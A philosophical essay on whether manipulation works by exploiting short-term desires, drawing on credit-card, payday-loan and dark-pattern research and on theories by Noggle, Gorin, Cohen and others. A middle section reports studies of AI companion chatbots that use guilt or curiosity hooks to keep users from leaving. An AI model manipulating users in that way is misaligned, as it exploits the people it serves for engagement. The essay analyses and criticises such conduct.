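Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that many credit cards at the time charged no interest to customers who paid the whole balance within about a month, but charged it on every purchase if they left even $1 unpaid. (A 2009 American law stopped card companies charging interest on the part of a balance already paid off.) They argue that if customers were rational and simply didn't know how soon they could repay, lenders would instead sell something like a flexible airline ticket, which is expensive to buy but cheap to change.

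The model shows how a lender could profit from naivety, but field evidence is needed to show that borrowers behave this way. Haiyan Shui and Lawrence Ausubel studied a large experiment in which a card company mailed different introductory offers to randomly chosen people. More of them accepted a lower rate for a short period than a slightly higher rate for a longer one, though most would have paid less with the longer offer, given how much they went on to borrow. They seem to have expected to clear the debt sooner than they did. Some may also have been bad at weighing the rate and the length of the offer together, which would be a mistake in arithmetic rather than a misjudgment of their self-control.

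If naivety is the problem, experience should reduce it. Payday loans are a good test because people take them out repeatedly. Americans paid $6 billion in interest and fees on them in 2016, according to *Are High Interest Loans Predatory* (2020), by Allcott and three other economists, who ran an experiment with a large payday lender. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, but the others were about right on average. Many of them would also pay for an incentive to stay out of debt. So most of these borrowers had learned how likely they were to borrow again, and they still did. The lender's profit from them can't depend on a false belief about when they will stop.

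### Pressing people at the moment of choice

Only the card mailing varied what the firm did, and it varied only the terms on offer. Experiments on "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, come closer to testing manipulation. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered a large sample of Americans a data protection service of doubtful value. Given a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11 percent accepted. With mild dark patterns, such as a "recommended" button for accepting and an extra screen for people who tried to refuse, 26 percent accepted. With aggressive ones, which made refusing slow and tedious, 42 percent did.

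Raising the price did not change how many people accepted under these designs. The aggressive version made people angry but the mild one mostly didn't, so the mild one may be the better choice for a business that wants to keep its customers.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and putting obstacles in the way of refusing all worked well, but messages telling people to act now did not. These results count against the route claim as an explanation of why these designs work. The messages that failed are about as close as a website gets to triggering an impulse, and someone who misreads a trick question and ticks the wrong box isn't acting on a short-term desire for the product. Obstacles fit the theory a little better, because they exploit the desire to finish with a boring page.

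Companion chatbots, which people use as artificial friends or partners, provide more direct evidence. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six popular apps and end each one by saying goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies to these farewells used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something they would miss. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave no such replies.

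They then tested the effect on 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built, then said goodbye to it. When it wished them a calm and peaceful day, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it said there was one more thing it wanted to say before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds. Replies that used guilt or metaphorical force (one described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm) also kept people longer than the plain goodbye, but had a smaller effect than the "one more thing" reply.

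People seemed to stay out of curiosity rather than because they expected to enjoy it. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" message rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 51 for the others, but were no more likely to think that continuing would be fun.

This is imperfect evidence of an impulse defeating a stated intention, because the intention was partly the experimenters' own. They told everyone to say goodbye and supplied the words, and some participants may not have particularly wanted to leave. However, in the 250 conversations the researchers read where people had replied to a manipulative message, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. Many of them were just being polite, and it would be odd to call politeness a craving. An extra 80 seconds also does little harm, though the study can't show whether the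 effect adds up over months of use or whether regular users learn to ignore it.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) gives some idea of regular use from users' own reports. Several described companions that ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion that it had made him feel better, and it asked him to say more about the feeling. Another's companion didn't try to stop him leaving for school, but sent him off cheerfully and asked to hear all about it that night. These reports have no comparison group, and friends say such things too.

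### Do firms intend it?

A firm can profit from its customers' impulses without planning to. Social media companies constantly test different versions of their products. If a company keeps whichever version people use for longest, it may end up with one that exploits poor self-control, or one that people simply like more. Allcott and colleagues suggest telling these apart by asking whether users would choose to have a feature if they were deciding in advance. They add that there isn't yet enough research on which features would pass.

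In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial. The 2026 brief describes this as liability for deliberately designing addictive platforms, but negligence is a failure to take proper care and doesn't require an intention to addict anyone.

De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know where the companions' replies come from, or whether the designers are aware of them. The companies do have a motive, since they earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that an app with the incentive to do this will be the one that decides. It is also suggestive that the exception, Flourish, is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social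 purpose.

Some of the replies look too clumsy to be a strategy, though. In another experiment, people who read the reply about grabbing the user's arm were far more inclined to give up the app than people who read a neutral goodbye (74 against 46 on a 100-point scale). A company that had studied its customers would avoid such messages, yet they made up about 13 percent of the manipulative replies on the real apps. Users also create many of the characters on Character.ai themselves.

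The curiosity message is more worrying in this respect, because it was the most effective and didn't reduce goodwill towards the company. De Freitas told Karpas that people aren't very good at noticing this tactic, though his own data suggest that participants noticed it and didn't mind much. They rated the message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more likely to want to leave the app or to warn others about it.

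### How powerful is advertising?

The oldest version of the charge that firms exploit impulses is about advertising, and sceptics have a strong case against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two sceptics. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. Michael Phillips accepted in 1997 that some advertising is manipulative, but he collected a large body of evidence that critics greatly exaggerate its power.

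Later research mostly supports Phillips's doubts about the power of advertising. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated the effect of television advertising for 288 brands. The effects were generally small, and many were indistinguishable from zero. For more than 80 percent of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money. If companies could create desires as Galbraith's demons do, one would expect their advertising to earn a better return.

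These are averages over everyone who might have seen an advertisement, most of whom were not about to buy anything. The effect on a few people could be much larger, as it seems to be with social media. A beer commercial probably does very little to the typical viewer. It could do more to someone like Frank, who is five months sober and watching alone on a Friday night, but his purchases would hardly change the brand's total sales.

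Timing may matter more than the quality of the message. A television advertisement usually reaches people hours or days before they could act on it, when they can still judge the product fairly calmly. The chatbot's "one more thing" reaches them as they are about to leave, and the extra screen on a website appears as they are trying to decline. This is consistent with the present-bias model, although none of these experiments compared the same message at different times.

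An advertisement could be an attempt at manipulation even if it had no effect, just as the co-worker's offer to Frank was objectionable whether or not he took the drink. So Phillips's evidence counts against the claim that advertisers control people, but it doesn't show whether they are trying to.

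## Is it the appeal to a short-term desire that makes influence manipulative?

If the route claim is true, influence through a short-term desire is always manipulation, and influence through a long-term goal never is. Both implications have counterexamples, but the first is more plausible, because tempting people does seem to be a way of manipulating them.

### Temptation

The philosopher J. P. Day's theory of tempting, which Hughes sets out before criticising it, comes close to the first prediction. For Day, a tempter offers someone a thing they believe will please that person. The offer is a temptation rather than an ordinary offer if the person wants the thing but thinks it wrong to have, and if the tempter makes the offer when the person's resistance is low. "Wrong" here includes imprudent, illegal and in bad taste as well as immoral. Day thinks that a person whose resistance is low has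 no room to deliberate, and so reacts automatically.

Frank's case fits most of this description. He wants a drink, he thinks he shouldn't have one, and the co-worker approaches him at a party where he is likely to be weak. Reacting automatically fits less well, because Frank thinks about the suggestion and finds it reasonable.

Day's theory is narrower than the route claim, since it covers only desires the target disapproves of. But it gives a reason why working through a short-term desire might be manipulative. The target already has a view about what to do, and the tempter gets them to act against that view without showing them that it is mistaken.

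One of Hughes's three main objections is to Day's claim that tempters must disguise temptations as ordinary offers because all temptations are immoral. Hughes replies that people can be tempted by something they know is wrong. A man planning to rob a bank with an employee's help doesn't need anyone to make the theft look respectable, and may only want to know whether he can get away with it.

Day also treats "tempt" like "provoke", so that anyone who is tempted to do something does it. Hughes thinks "tempt" is more like "dare". Smith can tempt Jones to rob a bank even if Jones takes a nap instead, but Smith hasn't lured Jones into a dark closet unless Jones goes in. This matters for the route claim too, because people who are tempted often deliberate and sometimes refuse. If temptation left them no choice, it would be obvious how it differed from persuasion.

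Hughes's last objection is that tempting someone isn't always immoral. A passenger who offers to pay the fine if the driver runs a red light is encouraging something illegal and imprudent, but Hughes doesn't think this is necessarily immoral. People can even be tempted to do good, if they wrongly believe that the good act is wrong. Hughes gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who bribed German soldiers to spare people's lives. This is a problem for Day but not for the route claim, which classifies some influence as manipulative without implying that it is wrong, so Schindler's bribes could have been both manipulative and right.

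A tempter can also try to lower someone's resistance instead of waiting until it is low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Cholbi suggests that ego depletion could wear down people's resistance to temptation and lead them to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Failed replications of ego depletion make this explanation doubtful, but people can wear each other down in other ways. A teenager who nags for a new phone every evening may succeed because the parent wants some peace.

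The parent's case shows that the route claim can cover pressure as well as treats. Nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail create an unpleasant situation that the target can end by giving in. The wish to end it is a short-term desire. Any theory that defines manipulation only as lying will miss these tactics.

### Honest offers

A host brings out cookies after a large dinner. One guest says she is full. The host mentions that the cookies are still warm and soft, and the guest says that sounds good and eats one. Half an hour later she feels slightly sick and wishes she hadn't.

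The host got the guest to eat a cookie by appealing to a short-term desire, and she ate it with little reflection and regretted it. Yet most people would call the host hospitable, or at worst a little pushy. The guest knew what she was being offered and how full she felt, the host told her nothing false, and she could easily have refused again.

Many ordinary pleasures begin with an appeal to a short-term desire. A waiter describes the chocolate tart, or a friend rings on the first hot day of the year and suggests leaving work early for a swim. Cohen gives the example of getting a friend to drop what they are doing and join you on an adventure, and thinks that whether this is manipulative depends heavily on the people and their relationship. If appealing to a short-term desire were enough to make influence manipulative, those differences wouldn't matter.

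A defender of the theory could accept that the host manipulates the guest, though harmlessly. That is consistent, but then the theory no longer distinguishes manipulation from hospitality, which is much of what we wanted it to do.

It would be better to say that influence is manipulative only if the short-term desire conflicts with a long-term goal the target holds. The guest has no such goal, as far as we know. If she had told the host that her doctor wanted her to avoid sugar, and he had kept holding the plate under her nose, we would think worse of him. With this condition, Frank's co-worker is still a manipulator, but the friend with the milkshake isn't, because the milkshake helps the woman on the sofa do what she had planned.

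This version is much more plausible, but under it the short-term desire alone no longer makes the influence manipulative. The influence is manipulative because the influencer gets someone to act against something they care about more, and there are many ways to do that without offering them a pleasure.

### Manipulation through lasting goals

The man who thought for two weeks before buying a worthless investment was trying to provide for his old age. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes another fraud that doesn't exploit an impulse. A swindler says he is a police officer trying to catch a dishonest bank teller, asks a woman to withdraw her life savings, and disappears with the money. She presumably thinks she is helping the police, and she isn't greedy or tempted.

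In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces the general Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. Noggle points out that Iago does much of this by insinuation. Once Othello is suspicious, he takes ordinary things as evidence, including a misplaced handkerchief that turns up with Cassio, Desdemona's supposed lover. Iago also inflames Othello's jealousy until Othello kills her.

A defender of the route claim could say that Othello kills in a rage, which is a very short-term motive. But he is enraged only because he loves Desdemona and cares about his honour, and Iago's plan would have failed if he had cared less about either. Othello would have acknowledged both concerns in his calmest moments, and after the murder he claims to have done nothing in hate, "but all in honour".

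Gaslighting depends even less on short-term desires. The gaslighter makes someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. This may take months, and he never needs to offer her anything she wants. Someone who is conscientious about admitting her mistakes may be easier to gaslight than someone who never admits them.

Some manipulators say only true things in support of a conclusion they sincerely believe. Even if one classed all the people above as deceivers, treating deception as a separate category would not account for these manipulators. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks these facts would mislead him, so she takes care not to mention them.

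Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a thesis, and she believes the thesis is true and justified. She knows of a true piece of evidence that the other person might see as counting against the thesis. She deliberately leaves that evidence out because she fears it would lead him to the wrong conclusion. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

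Suppose the pension adviser knows that her client won't be able to touch the money for many years. She thinks this shouldn't put the client off but suspects it would, so she doesn't mention it. The adviser's arguments are sound as far as they go, and the client pays in more because she wants to stop work at sixty. According to the route claim, this is simply persuasion. But the client could reasonably complain that the adviser had steered her by withholding this fact, even if she would still have chosen the pension after hearing everything.

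Breakey thinks the complaint is justified for three reasons. The target hasn't agreed to a discussion on these terms, the persuader doesn't respect his ability to weigh the evidence for himself, and she interferes with his control over his own life. A persuader who did this openly would also lose much of the benefit, because she is more convincing when she seems to be giving the whole picture.

Not every omission is rational manipulation. A speaker with five minutes may have to leave out a lot, and a science teacher doesn't have to bring up conspiracy theories. People expect salespeople and lawyers to argue for one side, so they know to look elsewhere for the other. Cases are harder to judge when the two people have different expectations. An adviser who earns a commission may think it is obvious that she is selling, while her client thinks he is getting impartial advice.

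### The mistake account

Robert Noggle's theory of manipulation would explain why the co-worker with the drink, Iago and the adviser are all manipulators, though they seem to have little in common. In his view, such people try to get someone to make a mistake. Noggle has worked on the theory for thirty years and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation.

In the 1996 paper, Noggle says that belief, desire and emotion are three "levers" that manipulators operate. Each has ideals it can fall short of, and manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

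Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to what they are deciding. A liar undermines the first ideal, while someone who distracts you with true but irrelevant facts, or deliberately hides a relevant one, undermines the second.

For Noggle, desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and tempting someone means trying to induce akrasia by making some other desire the strongest. His example is Satan reminding Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that Christ could turn the stones into bread. Conditioning can have a similar effect. According to a well-known story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway.

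Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food, and Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese. Gretel may have no false beliefs, and she already knew what he wanted. But if the sulking works, she gives his wishes more weight than they deserve that evening.

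Noggle also argues against defining manipulation by a list of methods, because the same method can lead people astray or guide them well. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail may be playing on our feelings or helping us see how serious their situation is. A psychologist can use conditioning to give a patient the desires she already thinks she should have. This objection applies directly to the route claim, which in effect defines manipulation by a single method.

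The 1996 theory worked best for trickery. It was less clear how it applied to pressure, since someone who gives in to nagging may know exactly what is happening. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against their own better judgment. If an incentive really makes something the target's best option, they make no mistake in taking it. Manipulative pressure is too weak to do that, and it succeeds because the target overreacts to it.

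The man whose friend got him to stay out by adding an immediate pull of 2 shows the difference. The evening would have been worthwhile for him only with a pull of more than 6, but because of his present bias, 2 was enough to keep him out. If he also judged that he ought to go home, he acted akratically, and a friend who relied on this was manipulating him.

The woman on the sofa was tempted just as strongly, but the milkshake got her to do what she already thought best. The mistake account therefore distinguishes two cases that look the same if we consider only which desire the influencer appealed to and how strongly.

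It can also handle Frank's case without settling whether people who give in to temptation change their minds. Frank makes a mistake whether he comes to believe, falsely, that one drink is safe or acts akratically by drinking while still thinking he shouldn't.

Noggle defended the full theory in his 2025 book, *Manipulation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice. The Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) lists an article by Noggle on the theory's four main elements and one by Cohen on the moral status of manipulation.

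### Rival definitions

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits Iago, gaslighting and the adviser's omission. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss. Frank's co-worker also makes his offer openly.

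Moti Gorin thinks that manipulators deliberately fail to track reasons. Cohen sets out Gorin's definition, which requires that the influence be deliberate and non-coercive and that at least one of four conditions hold:

1. The influencer believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants.
2. He believes the target has sufficient reason, but it isn't what motivates him.
3. It does motivate him, but he gets the target to act for some other reason.
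4. He uses means that don't reliably track reasons, such as background music.

The second condition covers people who use good arguments for bad purposes. In one of Gorin's examples, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. Jacques reasons carefully throughout, and no short-term desire is involved.

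The friend at the gym cares about the woman's reason to get fit, but he leads her there with a milkshake. More surprisingly, then, the third condition of Gorin's definition seems to imply that he is manipulating her, as the route claim does. Anyone who thinks he is only being helpful will see this as a problem for both.

Cohen finds problems with almost every part of this definition. The fourth condition is much too broad, since a friendly pat on the shoulder may encourage a colleague at a difficult moment without giving her any reason to feel encouraged, and nobody would call it manipulation. The first also counts innocent people as manipulative, such as a couple on a bad date who swap careless arguments to avoid silence. The second and third depend on ulterior motives, but the definition doesn't specify which ones matter.

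Massimo Renzo holds the related view that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, leading them to do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of which reasons count, since there are several kinds. The guest with the cookie has a reason to enjoy herself and a reason not to feel sick, so we can't tell whether the host interfered with her efforts until we know how much each reason should count.

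Michael Klenk looks at the influencer's attitude instead. In his view, manipulators are negligent in that they choose a method without caring whether it shows the target a reason to do what the manipulator wants. This may be the most useful definition for judging the companies discussed earlier. A firm that keeps whichever design holds users longest, and never asks whether they have a good reason to stay, is negligent in Klenk's sense even if it isn't trying to get anyone to make a mistake.

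Three of the definitions and the route claim give these results when we apply them to four of the cases:

| | Route claim | Hidden influence | Gorin | Mistake account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's co-worker | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| The friend with the milkshake | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| The host with the cookies | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
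| Iago | Mostly persuasion | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

In the table, the co-worker knows Frank shouldn't drink, and the host sincerely thinks his guest will enjoy the cookie. Most people would probably agree with the last column, although some would side with Gorin about the milkshake.

### Objections to the mistake account

Cohen calls Noggle's view perhaps the most compelling in the literature, but he thinks people can be manipulated without making any mistake. In one of his examples, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby has no preference between them. Daphne gives her good reasons for choosing B, then for moving to C, and then for moving to D. Gabby never notices the plan. Each step is reasonable, and she was always content with D.

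Noggle could give a fairly good reply. Gabby doesn't know that someone who stands to benefit is steering her towards D, and this seems relevant to how she should treat the advice. If Daphne deliberately keeps this fact from her, Gabby's beliefs fall short of the ideal even though every argument she hears is sound.

Cohen borrows a harder case from Anne Barnhill. A couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want to take. The other calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing the children. That decision involves no false belief, inappropriate emotion or akrasia, but the other parent's question certainly looks like manipulation.

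In 1996 Noggle set aside cases where the influencer changes someone's circumstances instead of their mind, and suggested calling this "maneuvering". He compared the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. Cohen replies that the two are hard to separate and that people don't use "manipulation" so narrowly. He adds that Noggle later counted some changes to the environment as manipulative, such as the placing of food in a cafeteria. The mistake account could apply if the partner had lied to the children about the trip, but here Cohen seems to be right.

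The camping trip is also a hard case for the route claim, because the parent gives in partly from a short-term desire to avoid a scene and partly from a lasting concern for their children.

Another of Cohen's cases is less convincing. You are hesitating over a decision, although everyone can see that you will eventually choose the option that is best for you. A friend, worried that you will miss your chance, badgers you until you shout that you'll take it. Cohen says your friend has manipulated you but you haven't made a mistake. Noggle could answer that your friend tried to make you more anxious than the situation called for, and that such anxiety is a faulty emotion even if the choice is a good one. How well this answer works depends on how urgent the decision was.

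Cohen also argues that a person can cause a mistake without manipulating anyone. A passer-by asks Smith, a bad-tempered man waiting at a street corner, whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has lied, but he has no interest in controlling what the passer-by does and pays no attention to how the passer-by's mind works. Noggle treats lying as a form of manipulation, so he would have to call Smith a manipulator. That is a slightly odd use of the word, but it doesn't seem a serious problem for Noggle's theory.

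Another difficulty is who decides what counts as a mistake. In 1996, Noggle argued that the influencer does. He wanted manipulation to parallel lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what they are saying. He also thought people should be able to tell whether they are acting manipulatively, and they can't always know what is really true or appropriate, or what the target thinks is ideal.

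Strangely, this implies that a sincere racist who stirs up fear of another group isn't manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and says that we should criticise the man for his racism instead. He says that a sincere advertiser isn't manipulating anyone either, just as someone who preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying if he believes it.

On Noggle's theory, an influencer must have some idea of what would be ideal for the target. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that the theory is unclear on an important point: how far the influencer must try to see things from the target's point of view when forming that idea. Werner doubts that the theory can require this and still hold that it doesn't matter whether the influencer's beliefs about the target are valid.

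Suppose Frank's co-worker sincerely thinks that recovering alcoholics should learn to drink in moderation, and has never asked Frank what he thinks. If only the co-worker's own opinion matters, he isn't manipulating Frank. If he also has to consider Frank's point of view, we need to know how hard he must try to understand it, and whether he is manipulating Frank if he tries and gets it wrong.

Noggle could reply that an honest but arrogant adviser has a different fault from a manipulator, and the comparison with lying gives him some support. Others reject his standard in favor of an objective one, based on whether the mental state really is faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Barnhill's suggestion that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point, which seems likely. People sometimes call a sincere zealot manipulative, but they also excuse others for meaning well.

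The entry also says it remains to be seen whether Noggle's claim about pressure and akrasia will convince people. That claim is the part of his theory closest to the route claim, and the camping trip gives some reason to doubt it. Even so, the mistake account explains far more of the cases than the route claim does.

### What the route claim gets right

Philosophers such as Cohen and Felicia Ackerman think no definition of manipulation will fit every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ackerman's list of features connected with manipulation, which includes deceptiveness, pressure and "playing upon non-rational impulses". She thinks none of them is necessary or sufficient. An appeal to impulse seems to be one common sign of manipulation among several.

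Joel Rudinow proposed something similar in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Short-term desires are an obvious weakness to play on. People often give them more weight than they later think they should have, and an influencer can exploit this by choosing the right moment, without saying anything false. The route claim is right about that, but manipulators can also exploit strengths, such as Othello's devotion to his wife or the swindler's victim's readiness to help the police.

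The influencer's knowledge also matters. Suppose a waiter at the retirement party has never met Frank and offers him a glass of wine, as he does everyone else. Frank might feel the same craving and find it just as hard to refuse, but the waiter wouldn't be manipulating him.

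## Is it acceptable to exploit an impulse for the target's own good?

The interests claim implies that the friend with the milkshake acts ethically because going to the gym is good for the woman on the sofa. Most people would approve of the friend, but their reasons may be that she already wanted to get fit, that he made the offer openly, and that she could have said no. We can test whether the benefit alone is enough by changing these features and keeping the benefit.

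### Four versions of the milkshake

In each version, the milkshake gets her to Tuesday's class and the exercise does her the same amount of good.

Suppose that on Sunday she tells her friend she'll try to get out of the class, and asks him to bribe her when she does. On Tuesday she says she's tired, he mentions the milkshake, and she goes. This is hard to object to, because he is carrying out her plan. Her request might even excuse things that would otherwise be rude, such as ringing her three times. But if he invented a fine for missing the class, she could fairly complain that he had lied to her when she had asked only for a bribe.

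Advance consent raises a difficulty if she tells him on Tuesday to leave her alone. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and to ignore him if he begged for release. The friend's similar instructions give him some reason to discount a complaint she predicted. He has less reason if she mentions something she couldn't have foreseen on Sunday, such as a sore throat. A little persistence is easier to justify in his case because he leaves her free to stay where she is, while the sailors kept Ulysses tied up.

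Suppose he never asked her, but she would have agreed if he had. If he makes her an open offer, not having asked matters little, because she can turn it down. It matters more if he lies to her that a mutual friend is waiting at the gym. He may be right that she would have agreed on Sunday to small lies like this, but that is only evidence of what she wants, not permission. Doctors act on what an unconscious patient would agree to because they can't ask the patient, whereas he could have rung her.

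In the third version, she tells him on Sunday that she hates it when he bribes her, and that she wants to get to the gym by herself or not at all. He offers the milkshake on Tuesday anyway, and she goes. The push and the result are the same as before, but this time she had asked him not to do it. The interests claim could explain why he was wrong if the offer damaged their friendship or her confidence. But he ought to have respected what she said even if she has forgotten about it by Wednesday and neither was damaged, and the interests claim can't explain why.

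It matters what she refused and when. "Not tonight", said from the sofa, may just express the reluctance he is trying to help her overcome. But her request on Sunday was a considered view about how she wants people to treat her, and he has at least as much reason to take it seriously as her wish to get fit.

Finally, suppose she never finds out. He persuades the café beside the gym to text her a voucher for a free milkshake, valid only that evening, and she thinks she has been lucky. Doing this once is like throwing her a surprise party. If he did it twice a week for a year, she would come to think of herself as a disciplined person, and she might pay for a marathon place because of that belief. She would also have had no chance to tell him to stop.

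### The case for yes

Someone could defend the friend in all four versions by arguing that manipulation is bad because it harms the target. Manipulators usually want something that would harm the target. Frank's co-worker endangers his recovery, and the fraudster takes his victim's savings. The woman at the gym loses nothing comparable, and she gets what she planned for.

Her friend also has to consider what will happen if he does nothing. At the moment of choice, present bias makes reasons about her future count for less, and the sofa still tempts her. Shafir (2015) makes a more general argument in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*. He argues that people can't avoid manipulation, and that when well-meaning people hold back out of a misplaced respect for autonomy, they leave everyone else at the mercy of those with worse intentions. He wants governments to regulate the worst manipulation, but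 he also thinks we should be more willing to manipulate for the good. In his view, it is more respectful to doubt that people deliberate well than to assume that they do.

This argument is most convincing when someone else is pushing people the other way. A campaign against smoking, for example, has to compete with tobacco companies. The argument is less convincing in the gym case, where the woman would face no outside pressure if her friend held back.

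The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more serious case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Few people would condemn him, since the danger is grave and he is protecting a decision that Tonya made herself.

However, the harm argument also implies that if manipulation can be wrong only because it harms the target, Irving has no moral reason to prefer an honest conversation, even one that would have worked just as well. According to the encyclopedia, he plausibly does have such a reason. It would then be natural to call his act pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong so far as it goes, though other reasons may outweigh the wrong.

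A defender of the harm argument could reply that manipulation is risky even when kindly meant. Tonya may find out and stop trusting Irving, and people who manipulate others for good causes may become too quick to judge a cause good. These risks are sensible reasons to make a habit of honesty, but they don't seem to be the whole explanation, because most of us would still prefer that Irving talk to Tonya honestly even if we knew that neither would happen.

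### Autonomy

The most common alternative is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own values and decisions. This explains why the friend shouldn't ignore the woman's refusal. It is harder to apply to Irving's case, because he seems to support Tonya's autonomy. The encyclopedia adds the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more careers to choose from and makes her better at examining her own beliefs.

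One could accept that manipulation of this kind isn't wrong at all, or one could say that Irving undermines Tonya's autonomy for an evening but increases it over her life as a whole. On this second view, he should have looked for another way because of the temporary loss, but the lasting gain made it right to act if there wasn't one. The second answer seems better, though it won't satisfy people who think nobody may reduce another person's autonomy today in order to increase it later.

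The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with whether manipulation is acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that manipulators usually leave the target able to choose, and rely on them to do so. She also denies that autonomous people would reject all manipulation if they thought about it. Her main example is romantic love, where people often present themselves selectively and play on each other's feelings, and might be sorry to stop.

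Buss is right that the woman with the secret voucher still chooses to go to the gym. But she misunderstands why the voucher arrived, and someone with false information is less able to achieve her own aims. People who enjoy some artful behavior from a lover also haven't thereby agreed to it from an insurance salesman, or even from a friend who thinks they should exercise.

### Respect

Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as things. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ...". Such a person cares about whether a reason will work, and a bad reason may work better than a good one. This explanation owes something to Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends.

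The friend is trying to help the woman and gains nothing from her fitness, so it isn't obvious in what sense he is using her. Massimo Renzo answers that the friend is still imposing an end on her, because he has made achieving her goal his own aim and isn't treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This fits the third version well, since she had told him how she wanted to pursue the goal, but it doesn't fit the first, where she had chosen both the goal and the method.

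People can influence each other respectfully without relying only on argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that Kant's idea of a rational agent is so intellectual that it might rule out every appeal to emotion. A friend who says "come on, it'll be fun" isn't being disrespectful, even though he gives little argument.

What counts as respect also depends on the relationship. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the two people's relationship. Friends usually allow each other some teasing and bribery. If the woman's employer texted her the same milkshake voucher to lower its insurance costs, she might feel that her fitness was none of its business.

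### Who knows best?

In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) adds an argument based on outcomes to the arguments from autonomy and respect, which don't depend on them. He thinks that Kantians and welfarists can both condemn manipulation. Kantians will object that it insults people's dignity and denies them agency. Welfarists, who judge acts by how well people's lives go, should object that it replaces a person's choice about their own life with that of an outsider, who probably lacks important information.

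The friend knows that the woman wants to get fit. He may not know that her knee hurts, or that she dreads the changing room and would happily swim instead. He may learn this if he asks her, or gives her reasons and listens to her reply, but probably not if he works directly on her craving. Sunstein also notes that people who choose badly perhaps have a right to make their own errors, and can learn from them. For example, after missing a month of classes, the woman might realize that she never liked the gym.

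People seem to know more than outsiders about what they care about, but they can be worse at predicting what they will do. The gym members in New England paid for far more visits than they made, and anyone who had seen the club's records could have warned them. So a well-informed outsider has the strongest case for stepping in when the target has stated a goal and is only misjudging how to reach it, and a much weaker case when the outsider has to guess the goal.

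Sunstein gives an example from his own family in which it is hard to decide who knew best. His father had been stumbling on the tennis court and went into hospital for tests. His mother told her husband that the doctors had found nothing serious. She told Sunstein that his father had an untreatable brain tumor and about a year to live, and that neither she nor Sunstein was going to tell him. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong.

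She had known her husband for many years, and she may have been right that he would be happier. But he might have spent the year differently if he had known it was his last, and only he could have decided that. She lied to him rather than appealing to an impulse, but the same considerations apply to both.

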